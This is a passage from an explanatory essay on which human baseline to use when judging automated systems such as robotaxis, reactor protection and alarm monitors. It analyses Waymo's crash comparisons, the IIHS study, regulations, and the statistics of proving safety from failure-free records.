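Even if the 94% figure is accurate, it is a share of crashes, not a crash rate. It would be the same if people crashed ten times as often or a tenth as often. It also leaves out every crash that drivers prevent. Suppose that in a million miles drivers meet 10,000 hazards, such as a child running into the road or a car ignoring a red light, and cope with all but two. Investigators could attribute both crashes to human error. A machine that coped with 99.9% of the same hazards would eliminate human error but crash ten times instead of twice.

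Workplaces also rarely record the slips that Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin describe, probably because somebody corrects them a few seconds later.

Crews in the Halden simulator did make such recoveries. In one scenario, the steam generators were losing water and two of the three level readings were faulty. Seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the generators dried out, but all seven started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. One team of analysts had put the probability of missing this second deadline at 31%. A machine required to act before the generators dry out could match these crews while failing 70% of the time, but one required only to prevent core damage would have to match crews that had no failures.

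### Four possible human baselines

The most obvious baseline is the average performance of everyone who does the job now, including people who are drunk, tired, distracted or new to it. A stricter baseline is a worker who is careful, sober, alert and competent. The third, stricter still, is an expert. A fourth is a person with modern safety equipment, such as a car that brakes by itself in an emergency.

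The choice matters because a small share of people can cause a large share of the harm. About 30% of American road deaths happen in crashes that involve a drunk driver. Without those crashes, the death rate would fall from about 1.2 to about 0.84 per 100 million miles.

Suppose sober, alert people drive 90% of the miles in some country and have one crash per million miles. Impaired or distracted people drive the other 10% and have six. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6, or 1.5 crashes per million miles. Suppose also that automatic emergency braking prevents 30% of crashes, and that experts crash half as often as other sober drivers. A machine that has 0.9 crashes per million miles then compares with people as follows:

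| Human baseline | Crashes per million miles | Does the machine match it? |
|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 1.5 | Yes |
| Average driver with emergency braking | 1.05 | Yes |
| Sober, alert driver | 1.0 | Yes |
| Sober, alert driver with emergency braking | 0.7 | No |
| Expert driver | 0.5 | No |

The strictest of these thresholds is a third of the loosest, although the roads and the people are the same.

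The average driver's performance is the easiest to measure, because accident records cover all drivers. It also reflects the harm that people suffer, including injuries caused by drunk drivers, even though drunk driving is illegal.

The careful driver's crash rate is harder to measure. Police may record that a driver who crashed was drunk, but nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and paying attention. Researchers have to estimate those miles or build a model of a careful driver.

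An expert baseline makes the most sense where only trained people may do the job, as with trains and reactors. But there are usually few experts and they seldom fail, so it can take many years to measure their failure rate. In the Halden scenario with the faulty level readings, only one of the three successful crews worked out which readings were wrong. That crew may have been better than the others or luckier, and one run is not enough to tell which.

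One argument for comparing the machine with a person who has modern equipment is that both then use current technology. If a new driverless car crashes less often than the average car on the road, part of the difference may come from brakes and sensors that a human driver could have too. Automatic emergency braking, for example, has been compulsory in all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The average car also becomes a stricter baseline every year as older cars disappear.

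The crane crew's conditions could also improve without a robot. The Energy Institute's analysts found the estimated error rate unacceptable and recommended relieving the time pressure. Removing that pressure completely would lower HEART's estimate from 0.018 to 0.003. A robot crane with an error probability of 0.01 would make errors less often than the crew as it works today, but more often than the same crew with enough time.

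### Three ways to apply a human baseline

A positive risk balance compares total harm, so a driverless car may cause crashes that no human would, provided that it prevents more harm than it causes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) defines it as a lower risk of injury and death than that of a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, which gives the human driver modern safety equipment. Other definitions refer only to human driving, which would allow a comparison with the average driver in an average car.

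Railways have a similar rule called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A new system must be at least as safe overall as an existing system of the same kind. (Op den Camp and de Gelder describe it as requiring the new system to be better, which is stricter than the name implies.) "Globally" means an improvement in one respect can make up for a decline in another. Suppose a metro line with drivers has four deaths per decade from collisions and six from accidents at doors and platforms. A driverless replacement with no collision deaths and eight at doors and platforms would qualify, since the total falls from ten to eight. The baseline here is a working railway with trained drivers, signals and automatic brakes. Once the driverless line is in service, it can become the baseline for the next one.

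Neither rule specifies how a machine should respond to a particular emergency. For that, Waymo uses a computer model of a driver who is not impaired and has their eyes on the conflict, or NIEON for short. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, explain how the company tests its software against this model:

1. Waymo collects scenarios in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. They come from human crashes and near-crashes, Waymo's own driving and experts' knowledge.
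2. The model driver reacts after a delay based on data from real drivers. The test tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best outcome.
3. Waymo's software faces the same scenario, usually in simulation.
4. Waymo compares collisions and the risk of serious injury across groups of similar scenarios. The software has to do about as well as the model or better in each group.

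No real driver performs as well as the model, because everyone looks away from the road at times, and a person in an emergency has to choose a direction without first seeing how each choice would turn out. When researchers put the model into reconstructions of real fatal crashes, in place of the road user who had to respond, it reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. To match it in those scenarios, a machine could leave no more than 16% of the original risk.

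The reconstructions include only cases that ended in a death and leave out the times when an ordinary driver responded well and nobody died, so they do not show that the average driver is six times worse than the model in general. The test covers only emergencies that someone else starts, and it leaves out broken sensors, which Waymo tests separately. It does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the results do not give a crash rate. Waymo developed both the software and the test, and Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying the model sometimes takes expert judgement.

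### The baselines named in law

*UN Regulation No 157* covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. Its baseline is a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The European Commission's 2022 regulation and the global rules of June 2026 use similar wording.

Regulation 157 also prohibits any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its guidance models a competent driver who takes 0.75 seconds to start braking after recognising a danger and then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 100 km/h, this driver needs at least 70 metres to stop. If the car in front swerves away and reveals a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead, the modelled driver can stop in time, so the machine should too. If the lorry is 40 metres ahead, braking cannot prevent the collision.

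Nolte and colleagues point out that the regulation, unlike the European Commission's, does not tie its human baseline to the machine's operating domain. British motorways, for example, carry about a fifth of the country's traffic but have only about 6% of its road deaths. A motorway system that only matched the average safety of human drivers across all roads could therefore cause more than three times as many deaths per mile as human drivers do on motorways.

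Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for roads to be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim is close to a positive risk balance. The government asked for evidence on the principles in 2025 and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

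British law already judges people by this standard. Driving is careless if it falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver, even if most drivers do the same. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the Court of Appeal held a learner on her third lesson to the standard of a competent driver. Requiring the same of a machine is therefore not an extra burden, although human drivers are mostly judged after something has gone wrong, while a machine must meet the standard before it may drive.

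In 2017, Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving found that licensing automated systems is justifiable only if they promise to reduce harm compared with human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". It did not specify that the comparison must be with a careful driver. The commission added that if the balance is positive, technically unavoidable risks do not rule out automated driving.

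The German regulation that followed in 2022 is less clear. Nolte and colleagues show that one clause allows a vehicle to operate in an area if it adds no significant danger beyond the usual risk of local traffic, so it must be about as safe as human drivers. Another clause requires tests to show that the vehicle is safer than human drivers. Other clauses, taken literally, forbid any danger to life, a requirement no vehicle could meet.

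The United States has no federal standard that names a human baseline for driverless cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against general safety standards. In July 2026, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, according to an opinion piece on the transport site Streetsblog (2026). The piece calls for these standards to cover situations such as a robotaxi having to clear a junction for an ambulance, because a vehicle can have few crashes and still obstruct emergency services. Setting a human baseline for this would require records of how often ordinary drivers block ambulances, which crash statistics do not include.

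"Careful and competent" also has no numerical definition. Op den Camp and de Gelder say that determining which collisions a competent driver can prevent is an important research topic. In one method they describe, expert assessors ride with human drivers and rate their driving, and researchers use the ratings to work out acceptable ranges for quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. So far, the method has been tested only on drivers following another car on a motorway. Extending it to all European traffic would take far more work, partly because countries differ in what they consider competent.

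### "Safer than the average human, therefore permissible"

The usual case for allowing a driverless car can be set out in four premises:

1. Society accepts the harm that average human drivers cause.
2. The machine causes less harm per mile than the average human driver.
3. Without the machine, average human drivers would drive the same miles.
4. If one way of doing a job causes less total harm than the way it replaces, it is permissible.

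It follows that the machine is permissible. Supporters of a stricter baseline can accept the empirical claim that the machine causes less harm than the average driver, but they object to the other steps in the argument.

Those who favour the careful driver as the standard deny that society accepts the harm average drivers cause. Much of that harm comes from drunk, reckless or inattentive driving, which society punishes but has failed to stop. On this view, licensing a machine that drives as badly as today's mix of sober and drunk drivers would officially approve a level of danger that the law condemns in a person. A defender of the average can answer that drunk drivers are on the road despite the law, so refusing the machine would leave their victims no better off.

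That answer works only if the machine replaces the drunk drivers. In the invented country, where drivers average 1.5 crashes per million miles, a machine with 1.2 would lower the average to 1.2 if everyone switched to it. If only the impaired drivers switched, the average would fall to 1.02. But if only the sober drivers switched, it would rise to 1.68, because they averaged one crash per million miles before switching. A machine that is safer than the average driver can therefore make the roads more dangerous.

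Another argument for the expert and equipment baselines is that average people would not always drive the same miles otherwise. A driverless train replaces a trained driver. A robotaxi that enters service in ten years will replace cars that mostly have emergency braking. Some of its passengers would otherwise have taken a bus, which is safer than almost any car. Supporters of a positive risk balance can accept all of this, as long as they compare the machine with whatever it actually replaces.

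Waymo's test requires the software to match human performance in each group of scenarios, so avoiding more collisions between cars could not make up for hitting more cyclists. Regulation 157 is stricter, because a good overall record does not excuse even one collision that a competent driver would have prevented. GAMAB allows gains in one area to offset losses in another. Its defenders can point out that requiring human performance in every situation could block a machine that would have saved many lives. This objection is strongest when the machine's weakness is permanent. If the developer can correct it in a few months, the only harm from waiting is what the machine would have prevented in the meantime.

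## Comparing driverless taxis with human drivers

Waymo's robotaxis provide the largest record for comparing a machine with the people who do the same job. By the end of June 2026, they had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with occasional advice from remote staff, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares their crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

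| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury than expected of human drivers, a reduction of 94.8%. These figures imply that human drivers would be expected to have about 58 such crashes and that Waymo had three. The rates for each city imply that two of the three were in San Francisco and one was in Phoenix.

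Three serious crashes is a small count, but it is enough to establish a large difference. The 95% upper confidence bound on the expected number is about 7.8, which is 87% below the benchmark of 58. The exact percentage is less certain, because Waymo classes a possible serious case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report, and one more confirmed case would change the reduction from 95% to 93%. Figures for single cities can be very weak evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes, 100% fewer than the benchmark, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 on average over the same distance and would have had none 15% of the time.

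Waymo tells the public that its cars are more than ten times safer than the average human driver, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot*. The ratio is about 19 for serious injuries, but between five and six for injuries of any kind. Waymo doesn't yet report deaths separately because its cars haven't driven enough miles to compare them with human drivers on deaths.

The advantage also varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for rear-end injury crashes, with 88 compared with 169 expected. These now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

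### Building the human benchmark

Waymo knows its own mileage and has to report its crashes. The crash rate for human drivers is harder to calculate because it combines police records with traffic estimates, and each correction to it changes the result of the comparison.

**Vehicles or crashes.** The right comparison counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, for both robotaxis and human drivers. Suppose two human-driven cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and then collides with another car has also crashed once in 100 miles. A researcher who compared that with the human figure of one crash per 200 miles would wrongly conclude that the robotaxi crashes twice as often.

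In the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. Counting vehicles rather than crashes therefore raises the human benchmark by nearly 80%. If the benchmark counted crashes instead, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be roughly two-thirds rather than 82%.

NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises its human injury-crash benchmark to account for them. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be 74%. The 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that the share may differ in its cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious-injury or airbag crashes. If police miss some of those crashes too, the true human rates are higher and Waymo's advantage is larger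 than it reports.

The benchmark leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven little. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so leaving them out raises the human crash rate. That is fair for a fleet that works on city streets, but the results do not apply to freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides separate human benchmarks for a later freeway comparison.

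Robotaxis spend more of their time in busy districts than most drivers do. In a hypothetical city, people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs. If they drive a quarter of their miles downtown, they average three crashes per million miles. A taxi fleet that drives three-quarters of its miles downtown should be compared with the five that people would average if they did the same.

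In *Dynamic Benchmarks*, Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024) made this adjustment by dividing the map into squares of about 1.3 square kilometres, calculating the human crash rate in each, and weighting it by Waymo's mileage there. Depending on crash severity, the benchmark rose by 10% to 47% in San Francisco and by 12% to 20% in Phoenix. In Los Angeles, the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise.

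Until June 2025, NHTSA required robotaxi companies to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Few human drivers would report such minor collisions, so including them would make Waymo look much worse by comparison. Comparing only crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag mostly avoids this problem, but leaves fewer crashes to count.

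Nearly all these choices favour Waymo, so it matters how much the result depends on them. Counting vehicles corrects a plain mismatch of units, but the corrections for unreported crashes and location are estimates and could be wrong. If we remove the correction for unreported crashes and then reduce the whole benchmark by the largest location effect that Chen and colleagues found, the benchmark falls to about 1.7 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would still be about 60% lower.

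Police records don't list vehicles that nothing touched, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a robotaxi brakes for no reason and two cars behind it collide with each other, Waymo's crash rate does not change.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) removed minor incidents from the robotaxi total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

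The researchers began with 1,692 reports that automated-vehicle companies had filed with NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. The researchers then dropped incidents that happened off public roads or under manual control, and those that were not really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also dropped two that had no usable description, which left 736.

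For each of these incidents, the three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They counted an airbag deployment as reportable, but usually not a complaint of pain by someone who then left the scene. At least two of them had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They judged 80 incidents reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and kept both groups.

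Waymo's cars had 64 of these 159 crashes in about 50 million miles of driving without a human driver. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Allowing for chance, the reduction could be between 60% and 75%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement about what people report. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents would have given a rate of 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 they were sure about would have given a rate 88% lower than the human one. The 68% figure is cautious because it includes the doubtful cases. Records of police involvement support this, as the companies' reports mentioned police in 68% of the crashes judged reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

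Results differed between cities:

| City | Waymo's driverless miles | Crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

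The Austin result is based on two crashes, too few to show much about how well Waymo drives there. With one crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate, and with three, 55% higher. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71, more than five times as high. Some of the gap comes from Waymo's corrections for unreported crashes and busy streets, and some probably comes from the area covered, since the lower estimate includes Oakland and other surrounding places while Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco. Waymo's current injury rate in the city, 0.67, is 47% below the lower estimate and 90% below Waymo's own benchmark. Waymo's rate is lower either way, but the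 size of the reduction depends more on which human estimate is used than on how its cars performed.

A safety record in one city does not automatically transfer to another. Waymo publishes comparisons with human drivers for only five of its 14 cities. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, built a model for insurers pricing robotaxi liability. When estimating a city's crash rate, the model gives that city's own Waymo record only 12% to 46% of the weight and takes the rest from the pooled record. A new city has no record of its own. Jang also treats each software release as a change in the risk, whereas Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many releases.

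### Objections to the comparison

A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside who could be injured in a crash. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Of these, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with people on board.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Airbag crashes are down by 82%, the same as injury crashes. The IIHS figures also suggest that empty cars explain only part of the difference. If every Waymo crash had been as likely to involve an injury as those with people on board, and crashes of unknown severity all counted as injury crashes, Waymo would have had about 66% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 75% without that adjustment.

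Robotaxis add traffic when they drive empty. If nearly half of their miles carry no passenger, as in California, an 82% reduction per mile is about a 65% reduction per passenger mile, compared with people driving their own cars. Ride-hailing drivers also cover empty miles, so the reduction shrinks less when a robotaxi replaces one of them.

Almost half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Slower crashes injure fewer people, so this difference could favour Waymo in injury comparisons. Waymo's location weighting partly corrects for this by comparing driving in the same neighbourhoods, but a single map square can contain both a fast main road and quiet side streets. The problem can't be fully corrected because nobody has human mileage broken down by speed limit. It is greater in the IIHS comparison,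 which isn't weighted by neighbourhood.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that Waymo's results might look less impressive if compared only with new cars that have modern safety equipment. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re have made that comparison using insurance claims. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, other people made nine claims against Waymo for property damage and two for injuries. These were reductions of 88% and 92% compared with all human-driven vehicles, and of 86% and 90% compared with vehicles from the model years 2018 to 2021.

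The percentages imply that the newer cars had about 15% to 20% fewer claims than the whole human fleet, so old cars account for little of Waymo's advantage. But a 2018 car is no longer new, and the study rests on only two injury claims. The study also counts third-party claims, which differ slightly from crashes. These claims mostly concern crashes for which the insured driver may be liable, so a robotaxi hit from behind would rarely appear in them.

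**Time of day.** The share of miles driven overnight is about four times as high for Waymo's cars as for human drivers, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, uses detailed traffic data to calculate human crash rates by hour. Between midnight and 4 a.m., these were two to six times the average, so ignoring the time of day makes Waymo look worse. People who drove in the same places and at the same times as Waymo would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Against this benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes and 90% fewer serious ones over 127 million miles.

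Night-time crash rates are high partly because of drunk and tired drivers. Matching the benchmark to the hours robotaxis drive therefore includes more of these drivers, although a robotaxi at 2 a.m. may be replacing a sober Uber driver. Waymo says no public data would allow a full comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) did compare driverless cars with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, with less favourable results, but Waymo had reported only about one million driverless miles by then.

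Careful, sober drivers would be a stricter baseline than the average driver, but no one has measured their crash rate. To match Waymo's rate, they would need fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. That seems unlikely, since even a perfect driver sometimes gets hit by other people.

Waymo employees designed the benchmark, chose the adjustments and wrote most of the papers behind them. This creates a risk of bias, although federal law requires the crash reports, journals have reviewed the main methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The IIHS study addresses that risk better because outsiders chose a different method and still found a large reduction.

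The IIHS study is not completely independent of Waymo, however. Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers, which is ordinary scientific cooperation. More importantly, IIHS had to take the mileage from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the companies involved.

The wording of those descriptions can matter. In a separate study of crash types, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) had a language model read the companies' accounts and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The model's answer matched in only seven of them, even though its instructions were to go by the contact and ignore fault. People might do better, but they would also be reading the company's version of events.

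### A check that needs no mileage

Jang also tests the comparison without mileage figures, by checking whether the mix of crash types in automated-vehicle crashes differs from that in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The analysis covers every company that reports to NHTSA, with 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024.

Every rear-end crash between two cars has one driver who strikes and one who is struck, so human drivers as a group strike and are struck equally often. In the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle struck them. If a vehicle's chance of being struck rises in proportion to its mileage, driverless vehicles hit the car in front about 88% less often per mile than human drivers do.

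That assumption could fail if robotaxis brake abruptly and get hit more often, which would make them look better at avoiding other cars than they are. The IIHS data include mileage, so they can be used to check this. Waymo's cars struck the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, though this figure is based on only two crashes. Other vehicles also struck Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. These figures show no sign that Waymo's cars avoid hitting others by getting hit more often.

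Jang found two other differences. The share of crashes that happened while turning across oncoming traffic was 23% to 46% as large among driverless crashes as among human ones, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 19% to 56%. The single-vehicle result is firmer, because misclassified crashes would make the difference look smaller than it is. The result for turns did not hold in every check of how the language model had classified the crashes. It could also partly reflect route planning, since a fleet that avoids difficult left turns will have fewer crashes while making them.

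These shares cannot show that driverless cars crash less often, because they would stay the same if a company's cars had twice as many crashes of every type. But the shares fit Waymo's own figures, in which intersection and single-vehicle crashes fell the most, and they do not depend on Waymo's mileage.

### Companies that publish no driverless mileage

IIHS judged 89 Waymo crashes to be reportable or possibly reportable, along with 50 involving Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Nobody can rank the three by safety from these counts, because only Waymo published the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

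Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA require mileage reports by month and place, with separate totals for driving with and without a human supervisor. They also want clearer crash reports, since reading every description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the current data are not good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion. Waymo supports stricter reporting, according to Axios, but legislation in Congress has stalled.

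Tesla's robotaxi service is now the most important gap in this comparison. In January 2026, Tesla began running robotaxis in Austin with no one supervising from inside the car, and by April it had about 25 such cars in Texas. By autumn, according to Understanding Robots, it had registered 578 Model Ys for the service in Texas, up from 181 at the end of July. It had also registered 158 Cybercabs, which cannot carry a safety driver because they have no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla also has some driverless cars in Florida, but all its robotaxis in California still have a safety driver.

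This shows that the service is real and growing quickly, although a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. It doesn't show how safe the service is, which can't be judged from crash counts without the mileage. Suppose Tesla's driverless cars had ten crashes serious enough for people to report to the police. Over two million miles, that would be five per million, somewhat worse than the human rate that IIHS calculated. Over ten million miles, it would be one per million, about 75% lower than the human rate.

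Other evidence about Tesla is weaker. Its cars in California have safety drivers, so their mileage would measure the software and the driver together. A passenger's smooth ride is little evidence of safety, because even human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes. Tesla's decision to expand suggests that it is confident in its software, and it may have good internal data. Until it publishes its driverless miles by city, outsiders cannot tell whether its cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers.

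## What a record without failures can prove

The machine in the invented chemical plant handled 1,000 alarms without missing one, while the operator misses one in 1,000. Whether the machine should take over depends partly on how much a record without failures proves.

If the machine's long-run failure rate is λ per alarm, it misses λ*n* of *n* alarms on average. With zero failures, the Poisson formula gives the chance that it misses none as *e*^(−λ*n*). To be confident at level *C* that the rate is no higher than λ, the owner needs a test so long that a machine with that rate would pass it with a probability of only 1 − *C*:

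*e*^(−λ*n*) = 1 − *C*, so *n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / λ

Here, ln is the natural logarithm. At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the upper confidence bound after *n* alarms without a miss is about 3/*n*.

After 1,000 alarms, the bound is therefore 3 in 1,000, three times the operator's rate. A machine as error-prone as the operator would have a 37% chance of handling 1,000 alarms without a miss, and one twice as error-prone would have a 14% chance, so this record alone is not enough to justify handing over the job. It would take 3,000 alarms without a miss to show at 95% confidence that the machine is at least as good as the operator, and about 4,600 to show it at 99%. At six alarms an hour, 3,000 alarms take three weeks, and the machine can run alongside the operator in the meantime.

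Going from 95% to 99% confidence lengthens the test by only about half, but proving a failure rate ten times lower makes it ten times longer. If the machine misses one alarm, the test must grow to about 4,700 alarms, with no second miss, to support the same conclusion at 95% confidence. The owner should decide beforehand how many misses to allow, because someone who keeps extending a test until the result looks good will pass too many bad machines.

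### How long the test takes

The same formula gives very different answers for different jobs:

| System | Rate to prove | Confidence | Exposure without failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm watcher | 1 in 1,000 alarms | 95% | 3,000 alarms | 3 weeks |
| Reactor protection system | 1 in 1,000 demands | 99% | 4,600 demands | 3 days, at one simulated demand a minute |
| Driverless cars | 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 95% | 275 million miles | 12.5 years, with 100 cars |
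| Flight-control software | 1 in a billion hours | 95% | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years, with one copy |

A reactor protection system shuts the reactor down when sensors detect danger. If such a demand came once a year, 4,600 real demands would take 4,600 years, but engineers can feed the system simulated sensor readings instead. Each tenfold reduction in the required failure rate still makes the test ten times longer. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites British nuclear industry guidelines under which assessors were never to assume a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. Demonstrating 10⁻⁴ at 99% confidence takes about a month of testing at one simulated demand a minute.

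Some requirements are far stricter. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, put the required probability of failure per demand at 10⁻⁷ for the protection system of Sizewell B and 10⁻⁹ for that of the EPR, a newer reactor then proposed for Britain. At one demand a minute, testing to these levels would take 88 years and nearly 9,000 years. Faster computers can shorten the tests, but a longer test doesn't remove every doubt. The simulated emergencies may be unrealistic, or the program that checks whether each response is right may contain a mistake.

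The figure for cars comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. They calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher than the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it applies only if nobody dies. A fleet whose true death rate was 20% below the human rate would average 2.4 deaths over that distance and have only a 9% chance of having none, so most such fleets would fail the test despite being safer than human drivers.

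A fairer test allows some deaths and asks whether the rate is clearly below the human one. Its length depends on its power, the chance that it will detect an improvement that really exists. For a fleet that is 20% safer, Kalra and Paddock calculate that 5 billion miles give a power of 50%, no better than a coin toss, and 11 billion give 80%. The distance depends heavily on how much safer the fleet is:

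| True death rate, compared with human drivers | Miles needed for 95% confidence and 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5% lower | 215 billion |
| 20% lower | 11 billion |
| 50% lower | 1.8 billion |
| 80% lower | 580 million |

The first two distances are from Kalra and Paddock. The other two come from the exact Poisson formula, because the approximation they used is unreliable for fewer than about 30 deaths. Together, Americans drive 215 billion miles in 26 days. Small improvements are hard to prove because halving the gap between two rates roughly quadruples the distance needed to tell them apart.

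Common failures are much easier to measure. A fleet would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury to show that it matches the human rate of 77 per 100 million miles.

Critics have questioned the assumption of 100 cars. The RAND report says that such a fleet would take 400 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles needed to estimate the death rate to within 20%. On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones pointed out that 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can prove before anyone allows its cars onto the roads in large numbers. A large fleet in public service can eventually provide this proof, but by then its passengers and other road users have taken the risk.

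### Why Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately

Waymo has accumulated 271.3 million driverless miles in public service, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. It still does not publish a separate comparison for fatal crashes.

One reason is that the 275 million miles must be free of deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car hit stopped vehicles at a San Francisco junction, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo's comparisons ignore fault, so a crash like this counts against its cars even if no driver could have avoided it. One fatal crash raises the distance needed to prove the same rate from 275 million to 435 million miles.

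The human benchmarks also differ. The RAND figure counts deaths on all American roads, including freeways and rural roads, while Waymo's method would count vehicles involved in fatal crashes on the city streets where the company operates. A crash that kills one person can involve three vehicles, and city streets may be more or less deadly per mile than roads in general.

Suppose the right benchmark were one vehicle in a fatal crash per 100 million miles. Over the distance Waymo has driven, human drivers would then average 2.7 fatal crashes and have none 7% of the time, so even a record with no fatal crashes would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo was better. With a benchmark of two per 100 million miles, human drivers would average 5.4. Waymo could then have one fatal crash and still be shown to be better, but not two, because human drivers would have two or fewer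 9% of the time. A single crash can therefore change the conclusion, even if someone else caused it.

Waymo publishes its benchmarks and methods in advance and makes a comparison only when a calculation shows that it has enough statistical power. These rules prevent it from choosing a lucky month to announce a result. It does not yet have enough power for fatal crashes, so the missing figure for them is not a sign of good or bad performance.

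Waymo's category of "serious injury or worse" includes fatal crashes. Waymo combines the two because counting serious injuries alone would make a technology that turned injuries into deaths look safer. The 95% reduction in that category makes fewer deaths likely, since many fatal crashes resemble crashes that cause serious injuries. But it doesn't rule out a rare fault that seldom injures anyone but kills the people it does injure.

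### Shortcuts for a test of 340,000 years

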